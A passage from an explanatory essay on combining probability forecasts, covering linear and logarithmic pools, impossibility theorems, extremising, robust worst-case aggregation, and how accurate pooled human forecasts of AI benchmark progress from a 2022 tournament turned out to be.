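The logarithmic pool gives the same result whether the evidence arrives before or after pooling, because the evidence adds the same amount to each forecaster's log odds and therefore to their average. Dietrich and List point out that a rule without this property can be manipulated. Under such a rule, a chairman who wanted the drug to look promising could average the forecasts before releasing the laboratory result, which would turn 55% into 82%.

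Elkin and Pettigrew don't think this failure is so serious. In their example, Daniel thinks that a horse called Sugar probably won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks it probably didn't. They then learn that Sugar won. Daniel now has the better record, so a pool of their forecasts for today's race should give him more weight than before, which a rule with fixed weights can't do.

Howard Raiffa proved in 1968 that, for the two orders to agree, each forecaster's weight must be multiplied by the probability they gave the evidence in advance, and the weights then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the laboratory result had a 50% chance of appearing for a drug that will win approval and a 5% chance for one that won't. Ruth would have given it a 32% chance of appearing and Tom 5.9%, so her weight rises from 50% to 84%. With the new weights, the average of their updated forecasts is 81.8%, the same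 as if their original forecasts had been averaged first and then updated.

This defence works if the weights represent how likely each forecaster is to be right, but it is less convincing if they represent something that laboratory results can't change, such as votes on a board.

The linear pool fails to preserve agreed independence for much the same reason. Suppose Ruth gives each of two drugs a 90% chance of approval, Tom gives each 10%, and both think the approvals are independent. The linear pool gives each drug 50%. But Ruth gives an 81% chance that both are approved and Tom gives 1%, so the pool gives 41% instead of the 25% that independence would imply. Once the first drug is approved, the pooled probability for the second rises to 82%. That makes sense to someone still working out which forecaster to trust, since the first approval is evidence for trusting Ruth, but not to someone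 who simply wants to adopt what Ruth and Tom agree on.

*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* proposes avoiding the problem by pooling only the basic events and letting those results constrain the others. Here we would pool the forecasts for each drug, giving 50% for each, and then use the agreed independence to get a 25% probability that both win. The drawback is that this pooled probability no longer depends only on what Ruth and Tom said about both drugs winning.

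It isn't clear that a pooling rule should always preserve independence. Dietrich and List argue that agreement about independence may be a numerical coincidence, and that a rule needs to preserve independence only when it reflects the causes of events.

### Pooling more than two outcomes

When there are several possible outcomes, the logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and then scales the results so that they add up to 100%. With two outcomes, this is the same as averaging the log odds. With three, the pooled probability of one outcome also depends on what the forecasters say about the other two. Elkin and Pettigrew demonstrate this with two weather forecasters, and more extreme numbers than theirs make the effect easier to see:

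| | Heavy rain | Light rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 49% | 1% | 50% |
| Tom | 1% | 49% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 7% | 7% | 50% |
| Logarithmic pool | 10.9% | 10.9% | 78.1% |
| Linear pool | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Ruth and Tom both give dry weather exactly 50%, but the logarithmic pool gives it 78%. The geometric mean is small wherever forecasters disagree, and here they disagree only about the kind of rain, so rescaling the means to sum to 100% moves probability from rain to dry weather. If Ruth and Tom had forecast only whether it would rain, the logarithmic pool would have given 50%. Whoever writes the questionnaire can change the pooled forecast by splitting an outcome in two. Dietrich and List consider protection against such manipulation one of the main arguments for an event-by-event rule.

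A forum post, *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, attributes the conflict to merging outcomes. Suppose Ruth and Tom see a photograph of clouds that both agree is ten times as likely before heavy rain as before light rain or none. It raises Ruth's probability of rain to 91% but Tom's only to 54%, because Tom expects any rain to be light. Once heavy and light rain are merged into a single outcome, how strongly the photograph supports rain depends on how likely each person thinks heavy rain is relative to light rain. A rule designed to treat shared evidence consistently therefore needs information about the separate outcomes.

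This seems to explain well why the conflict arises, but it doesn't determine which outcomes to use. Heavy rain could be divided by the hour it starts, and disagreement about the hour would then lower the pooled chance of rain even further.

The event-by-event requirement is also odd. Dietrich and List ask why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on the probabilities people give for that combination, when they have also given separate forecasts for snow and for wind.

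### What the theorems rule out

If there are at least three possible outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule that works event by event, respects unanimity and always produces individually coherent forecasts. János Aczél and Carl Wagner published a version of this theorem in 1980, and McConway published another in 1981. McConway's version starts from the requirement that merging outcomes before pooling should give the same answer as merging them afterwards. Dietrich and List explain that this requirement is equivalent to the event-by-event property.

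The theorem even rules out giving people different weights for different events. Suppose Ruth is the expert on heavy rain and Tom is the expert on everything else, so the pool uses her number for heavy rain and his for the other two outcomes. If she gives heavy rain 60% and the other outcomes 20% each, and he gives heavy rain 20% and the others 40% each, the pooled probabilities are 60%, 40% and 40%, which add up to 140%.

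The median pools each event separately and respects unanimity, but it isn't a linear pool, so it must sometimes break the probability axioms. Suppose three forecasters each give 80% to a different one of three outcomes and 10% to each of the others. The median for every outcome is 10%, so the medians add up to 30%, even though each forecaster's probabilities add up to 100%. Surveys that report the median answer to each of several related questions run the same risk.

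Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, showed that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only rule that meets the updating requirement. Without those conditions, other rules also meet it, and Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) described them in full in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*. They include logarithmic pools whose weights depend on the forecasts, as long as shared evidence leaves the weights unchanged. For a yes-or-no event and an odd number of forecasters, the median is one such pool. It gives all the weight to the middle forecaster, who stays in the middle when evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. Dietrich and List consider the conditions that single out the ordinary logarithmic pool too technical to be compelling in themselves.

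With three or more outcomes, a rule that works event by event and respects unanimity must be linear. Albert Madansky had shown in 1964 that a linear pool always meets the updating requirement only if one person has all the weight. Together these results produce an impossibility theorem, which states that no rule can have all three properties without such a dictator. In another 1984 paper, Genest reached a similar conclusion about two attractive requirements, which could be met only by a rule that ignored everybody but one person.

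Independence that all forecasters agree on is even harder to preserve. Dietrich and List cite a 1987 theorem that covers a large class of reasonable rules, including every linear and logarithmic pool. If there are at least five possible outcomes, the only rules in this class that always preserve independence are dictatorships.

The logarithmic pool can fail to preserve independence when there are five outcomes rather than four. Suppose Ruth and Tom each give two drugs, A and B, a 50% chance of approval and consider the approvals independent. With the four outcomes "both", "only A", "only B" and "neither", each outcome has a 25% chance and the pool preserves independence. Then split "both" according to which drug is approved first. Ruth gives 24% to A being first and 1% to B being first, and Tom gives the reverse. Their disagreement about the order lowers the pooled probability of "both" to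 11.6%. Each drug now has a 41% chance of approval, and learning that A has been approved lowers B's chance to 28%, although both forecasters consider the approvals independent.

These theorems matter less for a single yes-or-no question, because with only two outcomes the logarithmic pool works event by event, respects unanimity and meets the updating requirement. These properties conflict when the forecasts cover three or more outcomes, such as approval this year, approval later and no approval.

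Beyond that point, supporters of the linear pool must either give up the updating requirement or let the weights change with the evidence. Supporters of the logarithmic pool must accept that the answer depends on how the questions divide up the possibilities. Dietrich and List think the linear pool can be a fair compromise between people's opinions but is hard to justify as a way of finding the truth. They favour the logarithmic pool when everyone has the same information.

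When the forecasters have private information, Dietrich and List would give up unanimity instead. Their multiplicative pool multiplies the odds together without taking a root. They prove that only multiplicative pools give the same result whether one person learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards.

Elkin and Pettigrew consider having a group report the whole range, from 2% to 60%, instead of a single probability. They find that one rule of this general kind has every property on their list. But a minister who has to choose one budget may still need a single probability.

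### Why averaging calibrated forecasts spoils their calibration

The linear pool can also lose calibration, even for a yes-or-no event. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that if two or more calibrated forecasters sometimes differ, no weighted average of their forecasts is calibrated unless one forecaster has all the weight. Ruth and Tom's original 200 drugs, on which both are calibrated, illustrate this.

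| Forecasts | Average | Drugs | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 90% | 90% | 82 | 81 | 98.8% |
| One 90%, one 10% | 50% | 36 | 18 | 50% |
| Both 10% | 10% | 82 | 1 | 1.2% |

When both forecasters say 90%, each has separate evidence for the event, and the two pieces together justify more confidence than either alone, but the average is still 90%. The logarithmic pool would give the same three probabilities in this example, so switching to it wouldn't help.

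The general proof reuses the algebra that limited the average squared gap, in which a′, x and y are the outcome and the two forecasts, each with the prior subtracted. Calibration makes the average of a′x equal the average of x², and likewise for y. Now let z = (x + y)/2, which is the equal-weighted pool with the prior subtracted. If the pool were calibrated too, the average of a′z would equal the average of z². But

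average of a′z − average of z² = ¼ × average of (x − y)².

The right-hand side is zero only if the forecasters never differ. With weights w and 1 − w, the ¼ becomes w(1 − w). Because the difference is positive, outcomes vary more strongly with the pooled forecast than they would if it were calibrated, which means the pooled forecasts are on the whole too close to the prior.

In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) extended the result to forecasts of quantities such as temperature, where each forecast is a whole distribution. They use "coherent" in yet another sense, calling a pooling rule coherent if some group of jointly coherent forecasters exists for whom the rule always gives the true probability conditional on all their forecasts. Linear pools that give everyone some weight are never coherent in this sense, as Dawid and colleagues had already shown for yes-or-no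 events. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that averages of calibrated predictions are not coherent in this sense for any kind of numerical outcome.

Gneiting and Ranjan don't conclude that people should stop averaging. Real forecasters are seldom perfectly calibrated, and if each is overconfident, an average that is too cautious for ideal forecasters may be about right for them. This helps explain the linear pool's good record in practice. Ranjan and Gneiting keep the average but correct it with a curve fitted to past results. For forecasters like Ruth and Tom, this would mean extremising the average, or moving it away from 50%.

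### Repairing forecasts of related events

So far everyone has forecast the same events, but large projects often divide the events among forecasters, and the collected forecasts may then be impossible to combine as they stand. Suppose a health service will buy exactly one of three rival drugs. Three analysts each follow one drug, and they give their drugs an 80%, 50% and 10% chance of being chosen. Each analyst is coherent, but the probabilities add up to 140%, so no one person could coherently hold them all. The analysts may still be jointly coherent, since each could have private information that favours their own drug.

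Hess and Levine repair the numbers by replacing them with the nearest individually coherent set. Which set is nearest depends on how we measure distance. We could use the sum of the squared changes, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is based on the logarithmic score. Under that score, a forecaster's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The divergence is the extra penalty a forecaster should expect for using the original numbers if the repaired ones are right.

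| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' forecasts | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Nearest by squared distance | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Nearest by Kullback–Leibler divergence | 64.2% | 31.0% | 4.8% |

The first repair subtracts 15 points from each of the two leading drugs and all 10 from the third. The second multiplies every drug's odds by the same number, about 0.45, so it never reduces a small chance to zero.

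The theorem of Predd and colleagues guarantees that either repair improves the total score under its matching scoring rule. The analysts' original numbers have a Brier score of 0.30 if A wins, 0.90 if B wins and 1.70 if C wins. The squared-distance repair lowers these to 0.245, 0.845 and 1.545. An individual forecast can still get worse, as the first analyst's 80% does if A wins. Under the logarithmic score, the squared-distance repair's 0% for C would bring an infinite penalty if C won, so it makes sense to choose the distance that matches the score.

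Pooling is a special case of this repair. If Tom says 2% and Ruth says 60% about the same drug, one person could not coherently hold both numbers, and the nearest coherent forecast gives the drug a single probability. Hess and Levine show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the logarithmic pool, 14.9%. Swapping the original and repaired numbers in the divergence gives the linear pool, 31%, and so does using squared distance. They prove that the nearest coherent forecast is unique as long as some coherent forecast is a finite distance away. That condition fails for the Kullback–Leibler divergence when one person says 0% and another says 100% about the same event, and the logarithmic pool is undefined in the same case.

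In their basic form, these repairs treat all the forecasts as equally trustworthy. If the first analyst has spoken to the buyers and the other two are guessing, most of the 40 surplus points should be taken from B and C. Giving the first analyst's number more weight in the distance does this, but someone has to judge how much more she knows.

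## Why can the same forecasts call for different combined answers?

The pooling rules described so far use only the forecasts, so the same forecasts always give the same pooled probability. But the same forecasts can be based on very different evidence, and the probability supported by all the forecasters' evidence together may differ greatly from one case to another.

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. Ruth sees only the first coin, Tom sees only the second, and each forecasts whether the coins match. Whatever Ruth sees, Tom's coin has a 50% chance of matching it, so she forecasts 50%. Tom forecasts 50% for the same reason. Their combined evidence supports a forecast of 100% if the coins match and 0% if they don't, but someone who hears only their forecasts hears 50% from each of them in both cases.

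Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017) show in *Robust Forecast Aggregation* that no pooling rule can do better here than always forecasting 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who saw both coins would score 0. Ruth and Tom have made no mistake, since both are calibrated and their shared prior makes them jointly coherent.

The same problem can arise with more informative forecasts. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) describes a family of examples that we can adapt to drugs. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of drug. Ruth knows only whether a drug is a tablet or an injection, and Tom knows only whether it treats cancer. The last three columns of the table give three possible sets of approval rates.

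| Kind of drug | Ruth | Tom | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet for cancer | 60% | 60% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Tablet for another disease | 60% | 40% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Injection for cancer | 40% | 60% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Injection for another disease | 40% | 40% | 10% | 30% | 50% |

Ruth's and Tom's forecasts are correct under all three sets, and each pair of forecasts occurs a quarter of the time. But when both say 60%, the right combined answer is 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the set. A third person with enough past outcomes could find out which by counting how many drugs with two 60% forecasts won approval. With the coins, even a perfect record wouldn't help, because Ruth and Tom always say 50%.

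### Separate evidence and a known prior

The third person can work out the right answer from the forecasts if she also knows the shared prior and knows that Ruth's and Tom's evidence is independent given the outcome. This independence means that once we know whether the drug wins approval, knowing Ruth's evidence would not help us predict Tom's. The rule for combining the forecasts then follows from Bayes' rule.

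1. Call the prior odds o. Ruth's evidence multiplies them by some number r, so she reports odds of o × r.
2. Tom's evidence multiplies the prior odds by t, so he reports odds of o × t.
3. Because the evidence is independent given the outcome, the two pieces together multiply the prior odds by r × t. The combined odds should therefore be o × r × t.
4. Multiplying the two reported odds gives o × o × r × t, which counts the prior twice. Dividing by o corrects this.

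So

combined odds = Ruth's odds × Tom's odds ÷ prior odds.

With n forecasters, we multiply their odds together and divide by the prior odds n − 1 times. Arieli and colleagues credit this rule to a 1982 paper by Bordley. If the prior is 50%, the prior odds are 1, so the rule reduces to Dietrich and List's multiplicative pool. The table shows the rule's results for three pairs of forecasts.

| Forecasts | Prior 5% | Prior 50% | Prior 95% |
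|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 20% and 20% | 54% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% and 90% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 81% |

If the prior is 5%, Tom's 10% and Ruth's 90% can combine to 95%, which is higher than either, because both have evidence in the drug's favour. Tom's evidence raised his odds from 1:19 to 1:9. Ruth's is far stronger and multiplied her odds by 171. The two together should therefore leave us more confident than Ruth is alone.

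The combined answer for Ruth's and Tom's 20% forecasts depends on whether their evidence is separate. With a prior of 5%, each has evidence that multiplies the odds by 4.75, and two separate pieces of that strength raise the probability to 54%. If they have read the same report, there is only one piece of evidence, and the combined answer is 20%.

The rule must also change if the forecasters have different priors. The third person should then divide each forecaster's odds by that forecaster's own prior odds, which leaves only the effect of the evidence, and multiply her own prior odds by the results.

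What a decision maker should conclude from a forecast depends on what she expected to hear. *On the Proofs of the Predictive Synthesis Formula* (Masuda and Irie, 2024) reviews a 1985 result by Genest and Schervish that shows how. In their setting, a decision maker has her own probability p for an event and expects a forecaster, Ruth, to say m on average, but has no settled view about how Ruth's forecasts vary around m. To be consistent whatever that variation is, she must respond to a forecast f by moving to p + k(f − m), where k reflects how informative she thinks Ruth is. Suppose a minister starts at 30%, k is 0.5, and Ruth says 50%. The minister should move up to 45% if she expected Ruth to say 20%, but stay at 30% if she expected 50%.

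### Extremising

In practice the third person often knows neither the prior nor how the evidence is related. A common shortcut is to pool the forecasts and then extremise the result. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, replace the pooled probability p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

which raises the pooled odds to the power a. An exponent of 1 changes nothing, and a higher one moves the probability away from 50%. For Ruth and Tom's original 200 drugs, a = 2 is exactly right. When both say 90%, the pooled odds of 9 become 81, or 98.8%, and 81 of those 82 drugs do win approval.

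Baron and colleagues' first reason for extremising is that errors near the ends of the scale can be larger towards the middle than away from it. If the evidence supports 99%, a careless forecaster can be up to 99 points too low but only one point too high, so careless errors move the average towards 50%. They don't move the median if forecasters are equally likely to err in either direction.

The second reason also applies to the median. A forecaster who knows she is missing relevant evidence will sensibly stay closer to 50%. But a group whose members have different evidence should be more confident than any one of them, as with the 200 drugs.

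To see how much extremising real forecasts need, Baron and colleagues used data from the first year of a tournament in which 1,973 people forecast international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They looked for the exponent that gave the lowest average Brier score on 80 questions with two possible answers, separately for forecasters who rated themselves more expert on a question and those who rated themselves less expert.

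| Forecasters | Pool | Best exponent | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Average | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Average | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both reasons. Averages need more extremising than medians, and forecasts from the less expert group, who presumably know they are missing more information, need more than the experts' forecasts. After extremising, the less expert group even scores better than the experts.

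These exponents are less certain than their reported standard deviations suggest. Baron and colleagues report that leaving out one question at a time changes the exponents very little, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.09, but removing one question in 80 hardly changes the data. The usual correction for this method (the "jackknife") multiplies those figures by about nine, so the difference between the two groups could be partly chance. Baron and colleagues also chose the exponents and calculated the scores on the same questions, which makes the scores look somewhat better than they should. A forum post, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, expresses scepticism about extremising, partly because the analyst is free to choose the exponent, and one that suits old questions may not suit new ones.

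Extremising can also make a forecast worse. If Ruth and Tom both say 90% because they read the same trial summary, the right answer is 90%, but an exponent of 2 raises it to 98.8%. If they are overconfident, and only 70% of the drugs they both rate at 90% win approval, the pooled forecast should move towards 50%, with an exponent of about 0.4. Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best exponent was below 1, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when an analyst should make the average less extreme.

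With rare events, extremising can even move the forecast in the wrong direction. If the prior is 5%, the two forecasts of 20% based on separate evidence should combine to 54%, but an exponent of 2 lowers the pooled 20% to 5.9% because 20% is below 50%. The combined forecast should rise because 20% is above the prior. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) moves the average away from the overall mean of the outcomes, which for a yes-or-no event is the prior. For a rare disaster, where nearly every forecast is below 50%, the two adjustments will often move the forecast in opposite directions.

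### How much evidence do the forecasters share?

Satopää and colleagues wanted to explain how much extremising a group needs instead of fitting an exponent by trial and error. They start with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it one or more times, and Ruth and Tom each see one toss land heads. Each gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. If they saw the same toss, the combined answer is still 2/3, but if they saw different tosses, it is 4/5.

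Most groups share some of their evidence but not all of it. To cover these cases, Satopää and colleagues imagine a large pool of small, independent pieces of evidence, some positive and some negative. The event happens if the whole pool adds up to more than zero, which makes the prior 50%. Each forecaster sees the total for one part of the pool and calculates the probability that the whole is positive. Here is what their formula gives when two forecasters who see equally large parts both say 70%:

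| Share of each one's evidence that the other also has | Each sees 10% of the pool | Each sees 30% of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Half | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| None | 86.7% | 91.7% |

When forecasters share half their evidence, the extremising adjustment shrinks by well over half. So the combined forecast of people who work closely together, or who read the same few reports, needs little extremising even if each of them also knows a few things the others don't. Satopää and colleagues expect the right amount to be larger for bigger, more expert and more diverse groups, and smaller for harder problems.

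An analyst who has many forecasts from the same people can estimate how much evidence each pair shares. With only one question, there isn't enough data to do this, so Satopää and colleagues suggest assuming that everyone sees the same amount of evidence and that every pair shares the same amount. They call a pattern of overlaps "coherent" if some division of the pool of evidence could produce it. For example, two people can't each see three quarters of the pool and share nothing. This sense of "coherent" is separate from individual and joint coherence.

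Even with the right overlap, extremising can fail on a particular question. Suppose the evidence that Ruth and Tom share adds up to +3, and each also has private evidence that adds up to −2. Each has a total of +1, so both give the event more than 50%. But all the evidence together adds up to −1, so the right answer is below 50%. The shared evidence looks twice as strong as it is because both of them have counted it. Satopää and colleagues prove that if the forecasters' evidence differs at all, extremising slightly is more likely to improve a pool much like the logarithmic one than to harm it. That is a good reason to extremise over a long series of questions, but a much weaker reason to extremise a single important forecast.

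### Rules for the worst case

Robust aggregation is a more cautious approach. Arieli and colleagues look for the rule that performs best in the worst case, rather than estimating how the evidence is related. They define a rule's regret as the amount by which its expected Brier score exceeds that of someone who has all the evidence and knows how it arose. This equals the average squared distance between the rule's forecast and that person's. The worst case is the combination of prior and evidence that makes the regret largest.

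The example of the two coins shows that, with no restriction on the evidence, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.25. Always saying 50% achieves 0.25, and guaranteeing anything lower requires an assumption about the evidence.

Suppose one forecaster knows everything that the other knows, but we can't tell which is which. The simple average then has a worst-case regret of 0.0625. The worst case occurs when Tom knows only that the prior is 50% and Ruth knows the outcome, so the average is 25% or 75%, which is 25 points from the truth. Adopting the more extreme forecast is worse, with a worst-case regret of at least 0.0714. The best rule is a weighted average in which a forecast of x has weight 1/(x(1 − x)), so forecasts near 0% or 100% count for more. It combines forecasts of 10% and 50% into 20.6%, while the simple average is 30%. (For gaps of more than 40 points, the rule uses the square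 roots of these weights.) Its worst-case regret is 0.0225, and no rule can guarantee less.

Suppose Tom has a clue that leads him to say either 19.1% or 80.9%. Ruth has the same clue and one more. Usually her second clue confirms the way Tom is leaning and makes her certain. But in 23.6% of cases it reverses her view, and she says 80.9% when he says 19.1%, or the other way round. If a third person hears these two numbers but doesn't know who has the extra clue, the best forecast they can make is 50%. That is 30.9 points from Ruth's forecast, which is the right one, so the regret is 0.236 × 0.309², or 0.0225.

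Arieli and colleagues also consider two forecasters whose evidence is independent given the outcome. If we knew the prior, the odds-product rule would give the correct combined probability. Since we don't, they estimate the prior by averaging the two forecasts. For Tom's 2% and Ruth's 60% from the previous section, the estimate is 31%, and the rule gives 6.4%, far below the linear pool's 31% and the logarithmic pool's 14.9%. The rule with this estimated prior has a worst-case regret of 0.0260, and no rule can get below 0.0225.

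Later work has nearly closed that gap. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) reports that an algorithm published in 2025 reached a regret of 0.0226. The paper's own rule, a simple formula that adds up weighted log odds, reaches 0.022599, and the minimum is 0.022542. In a harder version of the problem, the evidence is about something that only changes the chance of the event, as a weather pattern changes the chance of rain. No rule can then guarantee a regret below 0.0234. The paper's rule guarantees 0.0255, while the older rules tested all exceed 0.03. For someone pooling two real forecasts, these refinements matter much less than whether the independence assumption is true, since without any assumption the worst case is about eleven times as bad.

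Even a large crowd's forecasts may not determine the best combined answer. Suppose that three quarters of the crowd say 75% and the rest say 25%. Arieli and colleagues describe two situations that would produce exactly these forecasts. In one, the prior is 50% and the event will happen, while in the other, the prior is 70% and it won't. (With a 70% prior, 96% of the crowd would say 75% if the event were going to happen.) Someone who also knew the prior could be almost certain of the outcome, but the forecasts are the same in both situations. By linking many such situations together, Arieli and colleagues prove that as the crowd grows, the worst-case regret of every rule approaches 0.25. But the theorem only sets a substantial lower limit on regret for very large crowds. Their formula for that limit gives almost exactly zero for 1,000 forecasters and 0.22 for 100,000.

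### Evidence with diminishing returns

The two coins pose a problem because neither is informative without the other. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for guarantees when the forecasters' signals are substitutes, meaning that each extra signal adds less the more we already know. They measure a rule by its improvement over the prior, as a percentage of the improvement from having all the evidence.

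Requiring that each extra signal be worth no more than the one before isn't enough. Suppose a referee tosses a coin and announces the result. If it lands heads, Ruth and Tom both learn the answer to the question. If it lands tails, they face the two-coin puzzle. On average, the first person's signal provides half of the possible improvement and the second person's provides the rest, so the returns never increase. Yet whenever the referee's coin lands tails, both say 50% and no pooling rule can help.

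Neyman and Roughgarden therefore use a stricter condition. Roughly, if everyone learns one forecaster's signal, any group of forecasters must become at least as good at predicting the forecast that any other group would make by sharing its evidence. Under this condition they prove the following guarantees:

| Forecasters | Pick one at random | Average | Average moved away from a known prior |
|---|---|---|---|
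| 2 | 50.0% | 70.6% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 52.0% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 33.6% | 41.2% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 24.8% | 31.4% |

The percentages fall as the group grows because a larger group has more evidence to compare with. For two forecasters, no rule that ignores the prior can guarantee more than the average does. This is a good reason to use the linear pool when only the forecasts are known, and it also shows that the prior is worth finding out.

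The last column multiplies the distance between the average and the prior by a fixed factor, which can't suit every group. The right factor for seven forecasters is 1 if they all have the same evidence, and much larger if their evidence is completely separate. Neyman and Roughgarden show that no single factor can guarantee more than 44% of the possible improvement in both cases.

### Asking for more than a probability

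Since the forecasts don't contain enough information, the person pooling them could ask for more. Baron and colleagues suggest asking forecasters how confident they would be if they had all the available evidence, but expect the answers to be noisy. The person pooling could also ask forecasters what they think the others will say. Chen and colleagues trace this approach to the "Bayesian truth serum" of 2004 and the "surprisingly popular" rule of 2017, which picks the answer that more people give than the crowd predicted.

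The puzzle of the crowd in which three quarters say 75% can be solved by also asking everyone to predict what share of the crowd will say 75%. If the prior is 50%, their predictions average 56%. The actual share is higher, which correctly indicates that the event will happen. If the prior is 70%, their predictions average 88%. The actual share is lower, which correctly indicates that the event won't happen. This works because the forecasters know the prior, and their predictions of each other reveal it.

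Predictions of other people's forecasts can also reveal shared evidence. In *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) study forecasters who estimate a quantity that is the sum of many signals. In the case where Ruth and Tom share evidence worth +3 and each has private evidence worth −2, each would report a total of +1. If Ruth is then asked to predict Tom's report, she says +3, the value of their shared evidence, because she doesn't know his private evidence and expects it to average zero. Subtracting her prediction once from the sum of their reports gives 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, the correct total.

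Frongillo and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, n well-chosen questions are enough to recover the best possible estimate in this model. With only d questions, the worst-case error is 1 − d/n of the error from ignoring everyone, so asking ten people five questions can remove half of it. They also show how to pay people so that honest answers are in their interest. However, Ruth must know what kinds of evidence Tom is likely to have, which is hard. Colleagues may know this about each other, but strangers who answer an online survey probably don't.

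Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, show that the combined answer can depend on how much forecasters think their evidence overlaps. Suppose a hypothesis and two rivals each start with a probability of 1/3. Ruth has ruled out one rival and Tom the other, so each gives the hypothesis 50%, although their combined evidence proves it. They then tell each other their probabilities and revise. If they believe they have ruled out different rivals, they reach 100%. If they wrongly believe they have ruled out the same one, they stay at 50%. If they think every degree of overlap is equally likely, they end at 69%. They agree in all three cases, so an outsider who sees only the final number can't tell whether it reflects all the evidence.

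Osipov and Osipov would rather have people share the evidence itself. They propose a play-money prediction market with a chat attached. A random draw decides which traders win, and those who bet on the hypothesis win with a probability equal to the final price, so the organiser never needs to know whether the hypothesis is true. They prove that such a market can reach an equilibrium in which people post what they know in the chat and trade as if the truth would decide the winners. But the payments depend only on the final price, so traders aren't penalised for an error they all share.

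Written reasons are useful even without a market. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) finds that forecasters are more accurate when their probabilities match their explanations. A forecaster might, for example, write that an event has a small chance but give it a high number, and someone who collects only the numbers can't catch that mismatch. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) applies the idea to AI forecasters, which receive different parts of the evidence and exchange reasons so that they don't simply copy each other.

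Two news articles may both rely on one press release, so someone has to check how much of the evidence is separate. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tests a forecasting system that makes this check before it combines the evidence. Removing the check worsened the system's Brier score from 0.0764 to 0.0824, more than any of the three other changes in the same comparison did.

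## How accurate are combined forecasts of AI capabilities?

Most of the guarantees in the previous section assume that the forecasters are calibrated. Enough forecasts of AI capabilities have now resolved to check this assumption. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated progress. When all the forecasts are too low, the pooled forecast is usually too low as well.

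### The 2022 forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 tournament questions had resolved, covering AI and other subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the results AI systems went on to achieve. Three of these results are scores on benchmarks, or standard tests: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

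| Observed result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four AI questions, and climate technology helps to explain why the two groups were still about equally accurate overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI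 but less accurate on climate. The AI results alone are therefore a poor reason to give experts more weight on every subject.

Overall, pooling improved accuracy. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the difference between the 50th and 84th percentiles. But individuals failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast and no evidence that it beat the trend forecast.

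The algorithms had an advantage, since many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Their success on such questions doesn't show that they would have done well at forecasting the AI benchmark results.

### Why pooling can't remove a shared error

Averaging improves on the individual forecasts only to the extent that they differ. For two forecasts x and y with equal weights, the Brier score of the average is

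average of the two Brier scores − ¼ × (x − y)².

When Ruth says 90% and Tom says 10%, their Brier scores average 0.41. Subtracting the second term, 0.16, gives the pooled forecast's score of 0.25. If the tournament's group averages of 9.7% and 24.6% are treated as two forecasts of an event that happened, their scores average 0.692. Pooling improves this only to 0.686, because both forecasts are far too low and the difference between them is much smaller than their errors.

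Adding more people doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that each person's error has the same variance, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the error in the average of n forecasts, as a fraction of one person's, is then

r + (1 − r)/n.

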